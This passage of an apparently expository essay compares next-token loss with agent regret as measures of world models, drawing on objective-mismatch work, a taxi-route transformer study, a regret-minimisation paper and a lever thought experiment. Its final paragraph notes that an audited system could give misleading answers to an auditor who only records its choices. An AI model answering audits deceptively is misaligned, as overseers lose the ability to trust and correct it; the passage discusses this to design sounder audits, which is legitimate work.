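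A planner that relies on these predictions will press the right lever forever. It fails every goal that requires passing through r, so its regret on those goals is 1, even if it is optimal on all the others. A base model might do better than a fixed table of predictions, because it also reads the history and could learn from several failed presses. But that wouldn't help with a goal that allows only one attempt.

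Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem objective mismatch, a name introduced in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Engineers fit a model to make recorded trajectories likely, then use it to maximise a reward that played no part in the fitting. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the resulting actions. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. They propose training the model and the policy together, so that an update to either one raises a lower bound on the agent's expected return. Next-token training on a corpus has no such joint objective.

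The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on random taxi rides is a milder example. Its top prediction is almost always a legal turn. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that many of the model's failures occur late in long rides. Training rides began about nine moves from their destination, but the typical distance was 32 moves in the test that produced the distorted street map. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination therefore make up 5.4% of the test, compared with 0.1% of the training distribution. An average excess loss of 0.001 nats on the training distribution could come entirely from an excess of one nat in these positions, which would add 0.054 nats per move in the test.

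The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of the test rides. In a harder test, at three moves in four, the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it rated least likely. It completed 63% of those rides.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the model's activations and found a much better map than its routes suggest. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from the activations at least 90% of the time. A linear probe found the correct next intersection for 89% of the tested pairs of intersection and legal turn. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

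The model's main problem was keeping track of its position on the map. In the rare positions, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and overlapping signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the completion rate in the harder test from 63% to 72%.

The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model failed the test on 94 of them. In every pair, the model's activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, in the continuations. A model can therefore have high regret, or score poorly on a test of behaviour, and still have an accurate world model in sense 2.

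*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why loss is a poor guide to regret. In the paper, a model predicts an opponent's moves in a game, and regret is the player's average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight, which is a different measure from δ. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose the model always gives the opponent's next move a two-thirds chance of being 0. A player who relies on the model will keep guessing 0 and lose almost every round to an opponent who always plays 1.

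Mohri and colleagues fix such a model by making it switch to predicting the observed frequencies of past moves once its regret becomes too high. If the decision maker also randomises slightly, the regret approaches zero against any opponent as the game gets longer. On the original data, the model almost never switches. With two possible actions and a million rounds, the total variation distance between the original and modified models' distributions over whole games can be less than two in a million. A researcher would need hundreds of thousands of games to tell the two models apart.

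In an experiment with small transformers, the modified model's next-token probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.020 in total variation, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original trained from different random starting points. But the theorem assumes that the context window covers the whole game. For a window that covers only half of it, Mohri and colleagues construct a model that no small change can fix unless the window is lengthened.

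### A good agent that need not know how often the lever works

The opposite case is an agent that has low regret but whose choices contain almost no information about the lever. Suppose the lever is the only way to reach s′, and the agent's goal is to reach s′, return to s, and repeat this 50 times, with no deadline. An agent that keeps pressing the lever and returning will succeed with probability 1, whether the lever works 30% of the time or 3%. Its regret is zero at a depth of about 100, yet its choices imply only that the lever sometimes works. The agent might behave as if the lever worked 90% of the time and still have zero regret on these goals.

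Making the goals deeper never changes this, and adding a deadline doesn't help by itself. If the agent must reach s′ within three presses, it succeeds 66% of the time, but it still has nothing to choose between. Now suppose there is another route, known to work half the time. The agent should choose the lever only if three presses have a better than even chance of success, which requires each press to work more than about 21% of the time. So a goal provides information about a probability only if the right choice depends on that probability.

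Anyone who cites a real agent's success as evidence of a world model needs to say which goals the agent pursued, how deep those goals were, and how often it succeeded. By contrast, a predictor with an excess loss of 0.001 nats can't assign the lever a probability of 90% if 10% of its predictions are about the lever.

### Benchmarks that nobody observes

For most real tasks, nobody knows the best achievable success rate, just as nobody knows the entropy floor of ordinary text. Richens and colleagues could calculate regret in their experiment because they generated the environment.

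Without these benchmarks, we can still find upper limits. The entropy of a choice among tokens is never negative, so the excess loss is at most the loss. No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so if an agent succeeds with probability w, then

δ = 1 − w / (best achievable probability) ≤ 1 − w.

For the lever, the limit on regret is far more useful than the limit on excess loss. The entropy floor for whether the lever works is 0.61 nats, so a perfect predictor has that loss. If we don't know the floor, we can conclude only that the predictor's error is at most 0.55. An optimal agent succeeds on every either-or goal with probability at least 0.55, so we can conclude that its regret on those goals is at most 0.45. The theorem's proof needs a limit on regret only for those goals, and with this one the theorem limits the error to 0.087. If we knew that the regret was zero, the limit on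 error would be only slightly better, at 0.065.

This doesn't work for goals that even an optimal agent rarely achieves, such as the simpler goals that Cifuentes proposes. For loss, replacing the floor with zero works well only when outcomes are nearly certain. At a typical loss on text of 1.90 nats per token, it limits the error in the next-token probabilities only to 0.97, and the largest possible error is 1.

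Lee and colleagues face the same difficulty with selectors that choose which of several programs to run. They prove that a selector's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice its excess loss. An excess of 0.01 nats allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. But the excess is measured relative to an ideal selector, which nobody has. ForeCritic's accuracy of 79.4% alone shows only that it is at most 20.6 points below the best possible.

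These upper limits can show that a system is good but never that it is bad, since a high loss may come from an unpredictable source and a low success rate from a hard goal. To show that a system is bad, we need a better system to compare it with, such as a model with a lower loss. If one agent achieves a goal 40% of the time and another achieves it 57% of the time, the first has a regret of at least 0.30.

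### Which model suits which use

Forecasting is the natural use for a predictor with low loss. Mohri and colleagues mention traders who use forecasts of the next price move and planners who order stock based on forecast demand. With perfect forecasts, someone who picks the best action each time will do at least as well on average as someone who commits to one action in advance. This assumes that the future resembles past data and that acting on the forecast doesn't change what happens. A trader whose trades move prices or cause rivals to react can't rely on low loss alone.

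Either model can simulate outcomes. The chance that the lever works at least once in five presses is 83%, and an error of up to 0.07 in the probability for a single press could put the estimate anywhere from 73% to 90%. The predictor can simulate anything the logs cover, while the table recovered from the agent includes only the states and actions the questioner has defined. The predictor is better for common situations, and the agent's table is better for rare situations that the agent's goals test thoroughly.

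A simulation may be unnecessary if the only purpose is to choose the best option. Lee and colleagues note that WMA, an earlier agent, did worse when it predicted the full next observation than when it made no prediction. Their direct selector, ForeCritic, replaced most of the real runs in two agents and a language-model judge in another. This cut average task times by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, while final scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals or improved.

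Checking an agent's plan before it acts is harder. Richens and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to do this, and that capable agents may operate in environments that people can't model. They suggest extracting the model from the agent itself, since its guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long tasks. But such a model may omit rare accidents like the jam, which safety checks are often meant to catch. It also contains the agent's mistakes, so a plan based on one of them will look sound when we check it against that model. A predictor trained on independent logs is a useful second check. If its estimate for the lever is 0.3 and the agent's choices imply 0.5, at least one of those numbers is badly wrong.

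The regret theorem can also limit what an agent can do. If the procedure recovers 0.40 for the lever instead of 0.30, the agent must have a regret of at least 0.58 on some goal of depth 101 or less. If it recovers 0.40 using goals of depth 1,001, the regret on one of those goals must be at least 0.96. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The limit applies to the range of goals the agent can achieve, so the same agent could still reach s′ 50 times without fail.

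An auditor may have to examine a system whose owner keeps its weights and probabilities private. Richens and colleagues point out that their method still works because it uses only the system's choices. The threshold bets that Nayebi analyses are another option. They concern a single press instead of 50, but the system must understand and accept a lottery with a known chance. With either method, if the auditor only records which option the system picks, the system can give misleading answers without consequence. If the auditor carried out a random sample of the goals or bets, such answers would lead to measurable regret. If the owner does allow access to the activations, the taxi model is a good reason to examine them too.
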